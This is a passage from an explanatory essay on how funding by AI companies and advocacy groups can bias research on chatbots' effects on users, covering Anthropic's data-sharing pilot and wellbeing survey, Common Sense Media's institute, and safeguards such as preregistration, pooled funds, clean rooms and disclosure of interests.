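Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report that Meta lists more than 1,000 people to whom it has given awards or fellowships, while a large database contains only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. This suggests that many researchers don't disclose the money, but it compares people with publications, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant while others may have published several papers. Research that involves a company can still produce unflattering results. OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab led to the widely reported finding that heavier users were lonelier.

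### What only companies can supply

AI companies have a good argument for being involved, because nobody else has as many records of real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. This gave them much more freedom than the summaries Anthropic had previously published using the same tool, then called Clio. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Early results from the Oxford team suggest that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed.

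These teams still weren't measuring user outcomes. Claude inferred people's feelings from the text, so the Oxford results can't show how anyone felt after closing the app. Claude was also interpreting its own conversations, and Anthropic's advice to grant applicants lists having a model grade itself as a common fault.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the company chose teams it already knew and trusted, and paid for the analysis. Anthropic edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories to hide ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. These decisions all seem reasonable, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of them.

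A company can also match usage records with what people say about their lives, which outsiders can rarely do. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March but only 624 of them (28%) again in September. The link doesn't show that deliberate use improves wellbeing, since people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately.

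The main finding suits Anthropic because it directs attention to users' habits instead of the product's design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn about this kind of research, citing fossil fuel companies that sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. The finding could still be true, and Zhao's result on daily use is consistent with it. Anthropic also published a less convenient result, that young adults reported the steepest fall in how capable they felt.

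### Advocates also want a particular result

An alarming test result can bring an advocacy group such as Common Sense Media publicity, donations and support for the laws it favours. When Common Sense Media launched the Institute, Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General who sits on its board, said that AI chatbots can damage young people's mental health, "too often with tragic outcomes". After that, it would be awkward for the Institute to report that most teenagers are fine. In its favour, Common Sense Media has published critical assessments of ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers are linked to its funders.

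The Institute says it is modelled on independent crash tests. In the United States, car insurers pay for many of those tests, and they lose money if the ratings are too high or too low. The Institute's funders have no such incentive to be accurate. Anthropic might even benefit from tests that embarrass Google and Meta, neither of which is a named funder.

Industrial selection can also work in reverse. A foundation that funds only researchers who already expect harm will receive mostly studies that report it, even if every team is honest. A project can also be independent of companies without being neutral. The MIT Media Lab calls ImpactBench independent because researchers, not the companies, evaluate the models. One of those researchers, Ravi Iyer, has separately argued that the law should presume harmful designs unsafe. His view is respectable, but legislators should know about it, just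 as they should know if a researcher had worked for OpenAI.

### What each protection prevents

Registering an analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever result looks best. Suppose a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, and a chatbot affects none of them. The chance that at least one will look significant is about 40%. If the team names its main outcome beforehand, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is 5%.

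Registration doesn't help if a company has already looked at the data. It could run five experiments privately and invite academics to register only the one it expects to go well. Some journals accept a study for publication before its results are in, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company could still check the results before it decides to take part. They suggest that a law could at least require companies to disclose what experiments they run, even if the results stay private. Legislators would then know how many times a company had tested a break prompt before it published one of the tests.

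A contractual right to publish stops a funder from suppressing a finding, and Anthropic's grants and data pilot both include one. A researcher might still soften a conclusion in the hope of another grant, so a funder could pay the whole sum at the start and rule out renewals. In the pilot, Anthropic could also review drafts for accuracy, and it asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method. A less scrupulous company could dispute the accuracy of any finding it disliked, so the contract should send such disputes to a third party.

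When several companies pay into a pooled fund and a third party selects the projects, no company can choose its own researchers. The Health Effects Institute has worked this way on air pollution since 1980, with money from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its 2000 reanalysis of two major studies linking air pollution to deaths largely confirmed their findings, which industry had challenged. A similar fund for chatbots would need little from each company. One cent a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users would raise $9 million, more than the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes combined. The third party should not be a campaigning organisation, because that would replace one bias with another.

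Independent custody of data makes it harder for a company to leave out inconvenient records or lose some by mistake. Academics had published several papers using a dataset from Facebook before they discovered that many users were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose "clean rooms" like those for US census data, where researchers analyse sensitive records without taking copies away, and an independent board decides who gets in. In its pilot, Anthropic kept the raw conversations on its own servers. It asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results, and the team identified no one in two weeks. That was a good test of privacy, but it couldn't show whether the sample of conversations was complete.

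Disclosing interests keeps readers from mistaking a funded study for an independent one, but it doesn't improve the study, and it fails when researchers don't realise what they should declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors acknowledged industry funding but declared no competing interests. Journals could ask specifically about past grants and special access to data, and legislative committees could ask witnesses the same questions. A witness from the Youth AI Safety Institute would then have to disclose both Common Sense Media's campaigning and the money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.
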